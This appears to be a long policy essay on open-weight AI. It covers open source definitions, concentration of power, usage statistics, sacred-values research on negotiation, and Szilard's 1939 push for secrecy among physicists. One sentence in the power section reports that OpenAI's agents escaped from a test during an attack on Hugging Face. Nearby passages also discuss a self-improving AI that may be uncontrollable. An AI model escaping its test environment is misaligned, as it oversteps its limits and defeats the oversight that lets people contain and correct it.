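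The term "open source" matters commercially because the European Union's AI Act exempts open source AI from some duties. A company that can call a restricted model open source gets the exemption and the goodwill while giving up less. According to Joomla Community Magazine, Jordan Maris, who follows European policy for the Open Source Initiative, described the choice in Brussels as one between Meta's vision of open source AI and the initiative's.

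Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has less reason to want a loose term. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* argues that openness comes in degrees and proposes describing a model's data, code, weights and documentation separately. The Open Source Initiative prefers a pass or fail test. These positions are more compatible than they sound, and the Mozilla Foundation endorsed the 2024 definition. Engineers learn more from a graded description, but a pass or fail test is more useful to legislators, who have to decide who qualifies for an exemption.

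In practice, developers use the word "open" loosely. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) presents a study by Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, who examined about 20,000 Hugging Face models found by searching for "open" and "open source". More than half had no licence, so users couldn't tell what they were allowed to do. About 23% had the Apache 2.0 licence. A growing number had custom licences that nominally grant the four freedoms but limit them, for example by restricting products with more than 100 million users.

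### Which models have passed

Volunteers reviewed 13 systems in 2024, mostly in May, using earlier drafts of the definition.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass under a different licence | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

Most volunteers couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. An employee of LLM360 reviewed the group's own models, Amber and CrystalCoder. The initiative says the results are not certifications, and it doesn't plan to certify individual systems. BLOOM missed the list mainly because its licence restricts how the model can be used.

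Of the five models that passed, four come from research groups and the fifth is Google's T5. None was near the frontier in 2024, and critics complain that no major commercial release meets the definition. By August 2026, half of the ten most used open models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that having an approved licence doesn't mean a model meets the AI definition.

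The Open Source Initiative had planned to update the definition by the end of 2026. By November, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), it had held only the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. It has also given Toscano a two-year fellowship to analyse newer models, such as Google's Gemma 4 (Open Source Initiative, 2026). Google and Amazon's cloud business are among the sponsors. Both publish models and would benefit from a definition their models could meet, so the initiative will need to give a good explanation for any loosening.

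### Whether anyone has a duty to publish

The Open Source AI Definition sets conditions for calling an AI system open source, but it doesn't require anyone to release one. A laboratory that never publishes a model doesn't violate the definition, and one that publishes restricted weights can comply by calling them something else.

Stallman's ethics is more demanding, but it doesn't include a general duty to publish either. He objects when open source supporters describe publishing source code as a gift to humanity, because this implies that a company may legitimately distribute a program without its source code. He thinks it is wrong to give people a program while denying them control of it, but that people who write or modify a program for their own use may keep it to themselves. He even counts a licence as nonfree if it forbids private modified versions.

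Hosted models are a harder case because the company never gives customers a copy. Stallman has long objected to services that do people's computing on someone else's machine, since users can't control what the program does. In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation urged Anthropic to give users its models, training settings and source code under a free licence. TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) explains that the request rested on copyright. Anthropic's training data reportedly included a book about Stallman whose licence requires derivative works to stay free. If a court decided that a model is a derivative work of every text in its training data, Anthropic might have a legal duty to release its models or stop distributing them. That duty would come from the book's licence, so it would not apply to a developer that hadn't trained on the book.

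The practical case for open source creates no duty to publish a model. Someone who supports openness for its results has no reason to publish a model if doing so would do more harm than good. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate discussion and leaves developers free to act on safety concerns.

The two traditions would therefore judge the possible terms of a coordination agreement quite differently.

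| What the agreement asks of a developer | On Stallman's view | On the practical view |
|---|---|---|
| Let nobody outside the laboratory use the model | Acceptable, since no user loses control | Acceptable if the harm avoided outweighs the lost benefits |
| Sell access but keep the weights private | Objectionable | Acceptable on the same condition |
| Publish the weights under a free licence after six months | Acceptable if the developer sells no access in the meantime | Acceptable if outside improvements can wait |
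| Publish now, but forbid harmful uses | Objectionable | Possibly useful, but not open source |

A developer that follows Stallman may find it harder to accept a ban on harmful uses than to withhold the model completely, although a negotiator might expect the ban to be the easiest compromise because the developer could still publish. Such a developer could agree to a capability threshold without breaking its principles, but would have good reason to object if closed laboratories kept selling access to models above that threshold.

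Merton's norms of science come closer to a duty to publish, because scientists disapprove of a colleague who keeps a discovery secret even if nobody else is using it. A developer may also have promised its staff or users that it will keep publishing, as Liang did at DeepSeek. If a developer says its principles require it to release a model, the other parties to an agreement should ask which principle it means, because a commitment to free software or open source would let it wait.

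## Openness as a check on concentrated power

Other supporters of open weights would find waiting much harder to accept. They fear that a few companies or governments will control advanced AI while everyone else depends on them, and they think this becomes more likely the longer powerful models stay private. Their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Closed models leave that control with a few companies or governments.
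3. Publishing weights spreads the control more widely.
4. Society is safer when many people hold this power than when few do.

### Howard, Mozilla and Zuckerberg

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by the AI researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard, argued against a white paper that proposed safety standards, and perhaps licences, for the most capable models. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of these will never do harm. A regulator who wants such a guarantee has to keep people away from the model and let them use only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company still have the full model and can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.

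Howard expected others to seek the same power. Criminals could steal the weights or blackmail someone into handing them over, and a large company or a government could train its own model for about $100 million, by his estimate. The "have-nots" would mostly be people who obey the law and can't afford a training run. He thought the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

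Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the same year, is milder. Its more than 1,800 signatories accepted that people can abuse open models but pointed out that closed technology has the same problem, and they warned that hasty regulation can concentrate power. They included executives from Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depended on open models, but also people with no such business, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies.

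In an August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, business and AI itself, where many systems with different owners would keep any single one from dominating. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise.

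### Four meanings of "democratising" AI

Supporters often say that publishing weights democratises AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that companies use the word for four goals, which can conflict.

| What becomes more democratic | Meaning | What published weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Some help, though many people need a simple hosted service more than a file |
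| Development | More people can adapt, study and build AI | A lot, for people with the skills and hardware |
| Profits | The money from AI reaches more people | Lower prices and business for other companies, but no redistribution |
| Governance | The people affected have a say in decisions about AI | Nothing directly |

Spreading the profits would take other measures, such as taxes or the proposed "Windfall Clause". A company that adopted this clause would have to donate part of its profits if they reached, say, 1% of the world's economic output.

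Publishing weights can conflict with democratic governance, because one company makes an irreversible decision for everyone. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-model company Stability AI, justified its open releases by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology, although Stability AI was itself unelected. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence over the other three goals, so that the public could choose to restrict a model as it restricts some medicines. Howard's supporters could reply that restricting a model would still leave it with the company that built it.

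Researchers are often vague about these goals too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that discuss democratisation and found that 75% of them didn't say what it was meant to achieve.

### How much power is at stake

Howard's argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. He accepts that if progress levels off, strict regulation would at worst be unnecessary and give established companies some undeserved protection. If progress continues, the first step of his argument becomes stronger but the fourth becomes harder to defend. A model that could make its owner more powerful than a state could also let a hostile stranger do great harm, which strengthens both the case for spreading control and the case for withholding the weights.

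The second step is partly right. Several closed laboratories compete for customers, which limits what any one of them can charge. Competition does less to reduce the dependence that Ben Brooks calls "digital feudalism" in the Berkman Klein Center's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A customer unhappy with one closed service can move to another but still can't inspect or modify the model. Howard's own account of how others would get such models suggests that control might spread to a few thousand rich or criminal organisations, which is wider than a handful of laboratories but not very reassuring.

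### Who has gained from open models

Customers have gained a lot from open models, but closed laboratories still seem to earn most of the money. The figures below come from OpenRouter and Vercel, two services that give programmers access to many developers' models.

| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
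| OpenRouter, a later snapshot | 69% | No figure |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |

The first row comes from a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that MIT Sloan describes, the second from the investor Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, and the third from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running models. Nagle also says it attracts people who are unusually willing to try open models, so its figures probably overstate how popular those models are.

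In June 2026 Anthropic had 32% of Vercel's tokens and 61% of the spending. Customers paid Anthropic about 14 times as much per token as for open models, though some of that difference must reflect harder work that open models could not do as well. Low prices help small businesses that could never afford Anthropic's models. But income pays for training the next frontier model, so open models have probably spread the use of AI more than the ability to build the best systems.

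Download records from Hugging Face show more people taking part in development. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. In their sample of the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. The team, which includes Hugging Face staff, acknowledges that downloads are only a rough guide to use.

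Longpre and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal competitors score 0.1. The index fell sharply after the image model Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 and thousands of people began adapting it. It started rising again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of the downloads of recent models. Control of open models can therefore become concentrated too, in different companies from before.

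Most people also can't run the largest open models. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A few well-equipped users account for most of the growth. Many of the others use small models, or versions that volunteers have compressed to fit ordinary computers. These volunteers depend on a few companies to train the original models, and would fall behind if those companies stopped publishing them.

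### The objection that open models entrench large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West criticised the third step in a 2023 paper. They argued, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, that people were wrongly applying the promises of open source software to AI, which needs costly resources that a few large technology companies hold. Someone who downloads a large model still has to rent chips, find data to adapt it and reach customers, often through those same companies.

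The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) applies this reasoning to DeepSeek. When DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% in a day, but Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's rose. The report argues that these three gained because cheaper models help companies that already own popular products, app stores or data centres. More efficient models lower cloud companies' costs, and people may use AI so much more that total demand for computing still grows.

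This objection shows that published weights spread less power than supporters often claim, but not that closed models would spread more. A hospital that runs an open model on Amazon's machines depends on Amazon but can move the model to another host. If it uses a closed model through Amazon, it depends on both Amazon and the model's developer. Removing one dependency is still useful, and Kak's signature on the Mozilla statement suggests that critics of big technology companies can agree with this.

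The objection is stronger when a large company gives away a model to sell something else, because publication then increases that company's power. In the earlier example, the chip company's free model took every customer from an independent developer. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports open source AI but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. In his view, people who want to spread power need many independent open developers, and open models from a single company are a poor substitute.

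### Whether spreading power makes people safer

Zuckerberg's lawyer example works because opposing sides in court can answer each other's arguments before a judge. Many dangerous uses of AI are different. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, having the same model doesn't protect the victims, because they still need a tested and manufactured vaccine. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI drug-discovery tools, which can also find new toxins. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers need such a tool, and everyone else can benefit from the resulting medicines without access to it.

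Zuckerberg replies that defenders will get more out of the same models than attackers because they will have more computing power, and that they will sometimes have better models too. This is fairly convincing for cybersecurity, where a large company can search its own code far more thoroughly than a lone attacker can. It is less convincing for biology, where defence also depends on factories and clinical trials. He proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, but these would have to be in place before an attack.

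His reply also weakens the ideal of equal power. His defenders include police and armed forces, which would need to stay more powerful than the people they protect. Meta also plans to auction computing power to customers who want more than the free version provides, so a rich litigant could still buy a better lawyer.

The hardest case for Zuckerberg's argument is an AI system that improves itself. He acknowledges that such a system, running on a fraction of the world's computing power, might become more capable than all the others combined. He proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. Safety would then depend on the restraint of a few companies, which is what he wanted to avoid. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, doubts that anyone could control such systems. If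 he is right, giving them to more people wouldn't help.

Howard relies more on the number of defenders. He thinks that most people will use powerful models to create and protect, and that millions of them will find threats that a few company employees would miss. He wants governments to regulate dangerous uses of models instead of their development, to secure places such as chemical laboratories, and to require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that a model can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to separate development from use, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. A rule covering only high-risk applications probably wouldn't have applied to that test.

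Howard also wants regulators to avoid choices that society can't undo, since concentrated power is hard to break up. But publishing weights can't be undone either, so his principle gives some support to short limits on publication that expire unless someone justifies renewing them. The argument about concentrated power is a better case against keeping dangerous models secret forever than for publishing them immediately.

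### Terms that could answer the fear of a cartel

People who fear concentrated power will distrust an agreement in which leading companies decide together what everyone else may have. Money from those companies would add to the distrust, because it would leave them in control and make the recipient look bought. But these people don't necessarily oppose every limit. The programmer Armin Ronacher accepts that some restrictions may be defensible, but objects when companies present all of them as in the public interest. Four kinds of terms could make an agreement easier for such people to accept.

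The first is a limit that also binds closed models. Suppose open models trail closed ones by four months, and an agreement delays the publication of weights by another six. Outsiders would be ten months behind. If closed laboratories also had to wait six months before selling access to their models, the gap would stay at four months. The limit would have to cover internal use as well, since a laboratory could otherwise spend the six months using its model to build the next one. In his essay, Zuckerberg treats this kind of private use as the greatest danger. Independent inspectors would need to work inside the laboratories to check for it.

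Outsiders would also need guaranteed access to models that the agreement keeps private. An ordinary API would not satisfy Howard, who values the ability to retrain a model and study its internal workings. Approved researchers, small companies and public bodies could do both on secure machines that the developer doesn't run. Publicly funded computing could help, and Mozilla supported it for researchers, start-ups and non-profits in a 2023 article for Fortune. Handing out copies of the weights would be riskier. In 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to approved applicants, and Seger and colleagues note that someone leaked them about a week later.

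Whoever chooses the approved users would hold considerable power, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An independent body could choose them instead, and could publish its criteria, reserve places for small organisations and explain each refusal.

Public oversight should also cover the limits themselves. Zuckerberg suggests an industry-wide version of Meta's board review, but directors chosen by the companies would do little to calm fears of a cartel. The Mozilla Foundation's *Sign the Petition* rejects self-regulation and asks for enforceable rules, but Howard fears that companies would capture a government licensing board. Seger and colleagues describe another option, a citizens' assembly whose members are drawn by lot to represent the population and hear from experts before making recommendations. An assembly would be slow, so it might set the general threshold and leave decisions about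 individual models to specialists. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for judging how much power such a process really has. One useful test would be whether the public body can order a model's release as well as forbid it.

Finally, each limit should have an expiry date. It could lapse after a year unless the public body published evidence for renewing it, so the companies would have to keep justifying the restriction. It could also lapse once an equally capable open model appeared elsewhere, because it would then mainly protect the members' sales. Automatic expiry is dangerous if a model could still help someone cause a catastrophe. For such models, the agreement could keep the weights private until the public body decided whether to renew the limit, with a firm deadline so that it couldn't delay forever.

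Closed laboratories would lose sales and secrecy under these terms, so they might refuse. If they accepted, someone who shares Howard's fears would have much less reason to object. A company that publishes models to sell chips would lose as much as before, so it would probably keep objecting, even if concentrated power had been its only stated concern.

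## What happens when people are offered money for a sacred value

Offering money to a developer with an absolute commitment to publishing weights may backfire. In several experiments, people who held a value sacred became angrier about a compromise when it included money, while people with weaker commitments did not.

Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* illustrates everyday sacred values with the example of asking people how much money their children, or their loyalty to their country, are worth. People find the question offensive as well as hard to answer.

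### Values as rules about actions

Psychologists also call these values "protected". *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposes that they come from moral rules about what a person may do, so people care about taking part in a transaction and not only about its results. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes people with a protected value for forests, who say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing. These people also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

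The bargaining model treated an absolute commitment as an infinite price, but Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite worth is coherent. Someone who valued forests infinitely would have to spend everything they had on protecting them, and nobody does. A rule against selling forests is much easier to keep, because it requires nothing of the owner until a buyer appears. Treating the commitment as a rule also explains why an offer can offend, since the buyer is inviting the owner to break the rule.

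### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, distinguish choices by what people have to give up:

- A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays a cleaner.
- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. In their example, a hospital director can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries.
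- A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. The director has one liver and two dying boys.

They asked 228 people to judge the director and measured their outrage on a seven-point scale. In the taboo case, outrage averaged 5.4 when he chose the equipment and salaries and 2.5 when he saved the boy. When he saved the boy, it averaged 1.5 if he decided at once and 3.4 if he deliberated for a long time. In the tragic case, long deliberation instead reduced outrage from 4.4 to 3.2.

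Communities disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt a child. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The experiment included only 12 libertarians, though the difference was large. Conservatives and liberals were also keener to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had just thought about such sales. Tetlock and colleagues call this reaffirming of a value after contemplating a breach of it "moral cleansing".

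### Peace deals with money and without

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students living in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed compromise on these issues, but only some refused it no matter how much their people would gain. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the "right of return", the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

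Participants considered a hypothetical peace deal that would create a Palestinian state beside Israel. A third of them, chosen at random, saw only the basic deal, another third saw it with an added material benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one example for each group.

| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
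| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
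| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Money and other benefits reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists. Among absolutists, they increased anger and support for violent resistance to the deal. In one version, the benefit was that Israelis would live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, and absolutist settlers still reacted worse than they did to the basic deal.

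The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters. The concession offered to settlers had no practical value, because the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel. Participants also did not seem to think that these concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so the gesture itself probably mattered.

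The participants were answering a survey about hypothetical treaties, and those who reported less anger would not necessarily have agreed to one. The effect of symbolic concessions on the settlers' overall support for violence was also statistically weak. But Ginges and colleagues found much the same reaction to material benefits in all three groups, on issues that could decide where the participants lived.

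### Iran's nuclear programme

Some of the same researchers then looked for this pattern in a newer dispute, over Iran's nuclear programme. In *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues concluded that some Iranians held the programme sacred. The study had only 72 participants, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010). It also left unclear whether participants meant nuclear energy or nuclear weapons.

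*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger online study that separated the two. The researchers asked 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy, and 14% said that Iran shouldn't stop developing it no matter how great the benefits. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. A second version added $40 billion for Iran from the United Nations, and a third threatened Iran with more sanctions if it refused.

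The reward and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers combined them. Both made people with a sacred value approve of the deal less and expect more public anger about it. Other participants responded about the same to every version. The result for anger is fairly solid, but the result for approval is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the effect's direction in advance.

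A second experiment asked 579 Iranians about nuclear weapons, and neither money nor sanctions backfired. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that people saw nuclear energy as more closely tied to national respect and religious duty than nuclear weapons were. But only 75 people held a sacred value, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The difference in backfire between the two experiments was not statistically significant.

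The basic deal on nuclear energy already required the same sacrifice from Israel as from Iran, but adding money still made committed Iranians like it less. If open-weight advocates react the same way, a closed laboratory that offers to match their restraint could make the offer less appealing by adding a payment.

### How firm the evidence is

Ginges, Atran and Medin worked on both the Palestinian and the Iranian studies, so the studies are not independent confirmations. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran reported further studies of Palestinians in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*. Hanselmann and Tanner, a separate team in Zurich, tested part of the theory in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*. They proposed that a sacred value can make a decision easier because people refuse to weigh it against anything else. In their two experiments, the difficulty of a decision and the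 negative emotion it caused followed different patterns, as this idea implies. That result supports the idea of a taboo trade-off more than it supports the backfire effect.

Other researchers have questioned how absolute these values are. Baron and Leshner point out that negotiators often falsely claim an issue is beyond compromise to get better terms. They also suspected that many sincere claims were generalisations that people hadn't thought through.

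In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as felling every tree in an old forest. In 57% of cases, they ruled out the action, whatever its benefits. The researchers then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify the action. The students thought of one in about half of those cases, but withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals. In a later experiment, some participants looked for exceptions on half the issues. The share of values they held absolutely fell from 48% to 34% on those issues and barely changed on the others.

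Most of the exceptions in the later experiment exchanged like for like, such as losing some lives to save more. The earlier questions may have suggested this kind of answer, but in about two-thirds of conflicts between protected values, participants who had to choose between government programmes also saw nothing immoral in cutting one to spare the other. People were also less absolute about their values when the harm was small or unlikely.

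These results are compatible with the field experiments. Offers of money made committed people angrier, while other moral considerations persuaded some people to make exceptions. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) similarly reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic.

*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that describing outcomes as gains or as losses changed the choices of people with few protected values but not those of people with strong ones. This kind of reframing differs from Tetlock's because it leaves the moral conflict unchanged, but the result suggests that deeply committed people pay more attention to the substance of a choice than to how a negotiator phrases it.

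Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found in *The reality and myth of sacred issues in ideologically-based negotiations* (2009) that sacred issues had no effect on the outcome when negotiators thought they had poor alternatives to a deal. They suggest that acting on a principle may depend on whether a person's circumstances allow it, and that "pseudo-sacred" is sometimes a better term than "sacred". *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most of the evidence for deference to sacred values comes from low-stakes settings, and that people must make more trade-offs as the stakes rise.

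People who give way under pressure may still have held the value sincerely. A start-up with three months' cash might accept an offer that a well-funded company like DeepSeek can afford to refuse, even if the start-up's founder believes just as strongly in openness.

### Whether open weights can be sacred

None of these experiments concerned software or AI, so applying them to advocates of open weights is an extrapolation. The closest evidence is the survey of junior life scientists, in which those who published to advance knowledge wanted more money to give up publishing. Wanting more money is different from refusing any amount, and many AI researchers may likewise strongly prefer openness without holding it sacred.

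A recent cause such as open weights can become a sacred value, as Iran's nuclear programme did, though it was new compared with Jerusalem. Some advocates probably see publishing as part of who they are and could be insulted by an offer of payment. A follower of Stallman, however, might object more to a ban on harmful uses than to a payment for keeping a model entirely private. A libertarian might have no objection to a voluntary payment but be furious about a government ban.

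The experiments suggest how people who hold openness sacred would respond to several proposals, and how people who only claim to hold it sacred would respond differently.

| Proposal | Someone who holds openness sacred | Someone who claims this to get better terms |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories pay the developer to withhold a model | Becomes more hostile | Settles if the payment is high enough |
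| Closed laboratories accept the same limit on their own models | Becomes less hostile | Accepts if the limit helps the business |
| Closed laboratories accept the same limit and also pay | Likes it less than the same limit without payment | Likes it more |
| Closed laboratories acknowledge what they owe to open research | Becomes less hostile | Changes little |
| Closed laboratories publish some older models in return | May accept, as an exchange of like for like | Accepts if those models are useful |
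| Independent experts show that the model endangers lives | May accept withholding as a tragic choice | Changes little unless the danger would cost money |

Recognition is the easiest of these proposals to carry out. OpenAI, for example, could say publicly that it built its language models on a design that Google researchers published, and that withholding a model is a real loss for the people who would have used it. Survey participants may accept such a statement as sincere, but actual advocates might dismiss it as public relations, especially if the company was lobbying against open models at the same time.

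It is harder to predict from the Palestinian experiments how advocates of open weights would respond to equal sacrifice. Each symbolic concession in those experiments involved something the other side held sacred, whereas closed laboratories keep their weights private mainly for commercial and safety reasons. Advocates might respect these laboratories for giving up sales, as evidence of good faith, but this would not be the same gesture as giving up a sacred claim.

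A developer who holds openness as a principle will probably accept a limit that protects people more readily than one that looks like a deal, because the developer is then weighing openness against lives instead of money. Suppose a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. A negotiator could ask its developer to name a price for withholding it, or could show the developer the test results and ask what it would take to release the model safely. The second approach works only if the developer trusts the tests. If the danger later turned out to be a pretext, the developer would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

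Researchers could test these predictions by adapting the Iranian study. They would ask developers and users of open models whether withholding a dangerous model is acceptable, acceptable only for a large enough benefit, or unacceptable whatever the benefit. They would then show each person one randomly chosen version of an agreement. If one in seven chose the last answer, as in Iran, a survey of 1,400 people would include about 200 who did. If a payment made those 200 more favourable to the agreement, openness would not be a sacred value in the sense that Ginges and colleagues describe. The survey should also offer different sums, because Ginges and colleagues compared deals with and without an incentive, which doesn't show whether a larger incentive offends more.

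### Companies and the people in them

The findings apply to the people who could obstruct the deal, such as a founder with a controlling stake, researchers who might resign, or programmers who might stop contributing. The company itself cannot take offense, and its directors may treat an offer as a routine decision.

An offer of money to stop publishing can fail even if only a minority of a laboratory's researchers hold openness sacred. Suppose a laboratory would stop publishing for $50 million, and a rival offers $60 million. Of the laboratory's 100 researchers, 14 hold openness sacred, and seven of them resign when they hear about the payment. If replacing each one costs $2 million, the laboratory would now need $64 million, which is more than the rival offered. The rival could offer more, but might then lose the goodwill of the researchers who had stayed.

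Refusing an offer can still hurt managers if they take a long time to do it. The hospital director in Tetlock and colleagues' study attracted more outrage when he took a long time to decide to save the boy, and a chief executive who spent a month considering a payment might also lose the trust of committed staff. The chief executive therefore has a reason to reject the offer immediately and publicly, perhaps with a new promise to stay open, which would make any later compromise harder to explain.

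In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod reject the usual advice to leave sacred values until the end of a negotiation or to get around them with material incentives. For an agreement on weights, that would mean asking a laboratory's researchers what openness means to them before discussing money with its managers. If nobody there holds openness sacred, the parties can still negotiate a price.

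## When scientists were asked to withhold results

The people in those experiments mostly judged imaginary deals, but scientists committed to open publication have sometimes faced real requests to withhold results. Nuclear physicists received one in 1939, academic cryptographers came under similar pressure from 1977, and in 2011 the American government asked two teams of virologists to leave details out of papers on bird flu.

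### Szilard's request to the physicists

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a uranium atom can split when a neutron, a particle from an atom's nucleus, hits it. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that by 1935 Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found secrecy alien. His patents also made them suspect that he wanted money, though he had taken them out to control how his ideas were used.

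In January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he put the chance of a chain reaction at only about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a 10% chance is not remote if it means people may die.

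On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to try the same experiments. Szilard later remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to emit neutrons, but in their surviving letters he wrote only that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back papers, that they had reached no conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work and didn't mention secrecy. The French now knew that Fermi was a competitor and had no reason to think he would wait. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that uranium emits neutrons.

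The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review* when Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority.

Joliot received a definite proposal only on 31 March, when Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled from Princeton. He proposed that scientists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them until everyone was sure publication would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

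Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work was harmless and that the group had now joined the plan. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing now.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each split releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart says this paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. That judgement may be slightly harsh, because the paper helped to start the British programme as well as the German one, and Joliot had disclosed the existence of the neutrons before anyone made him a proper offer.

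### Principle, priority and distrust

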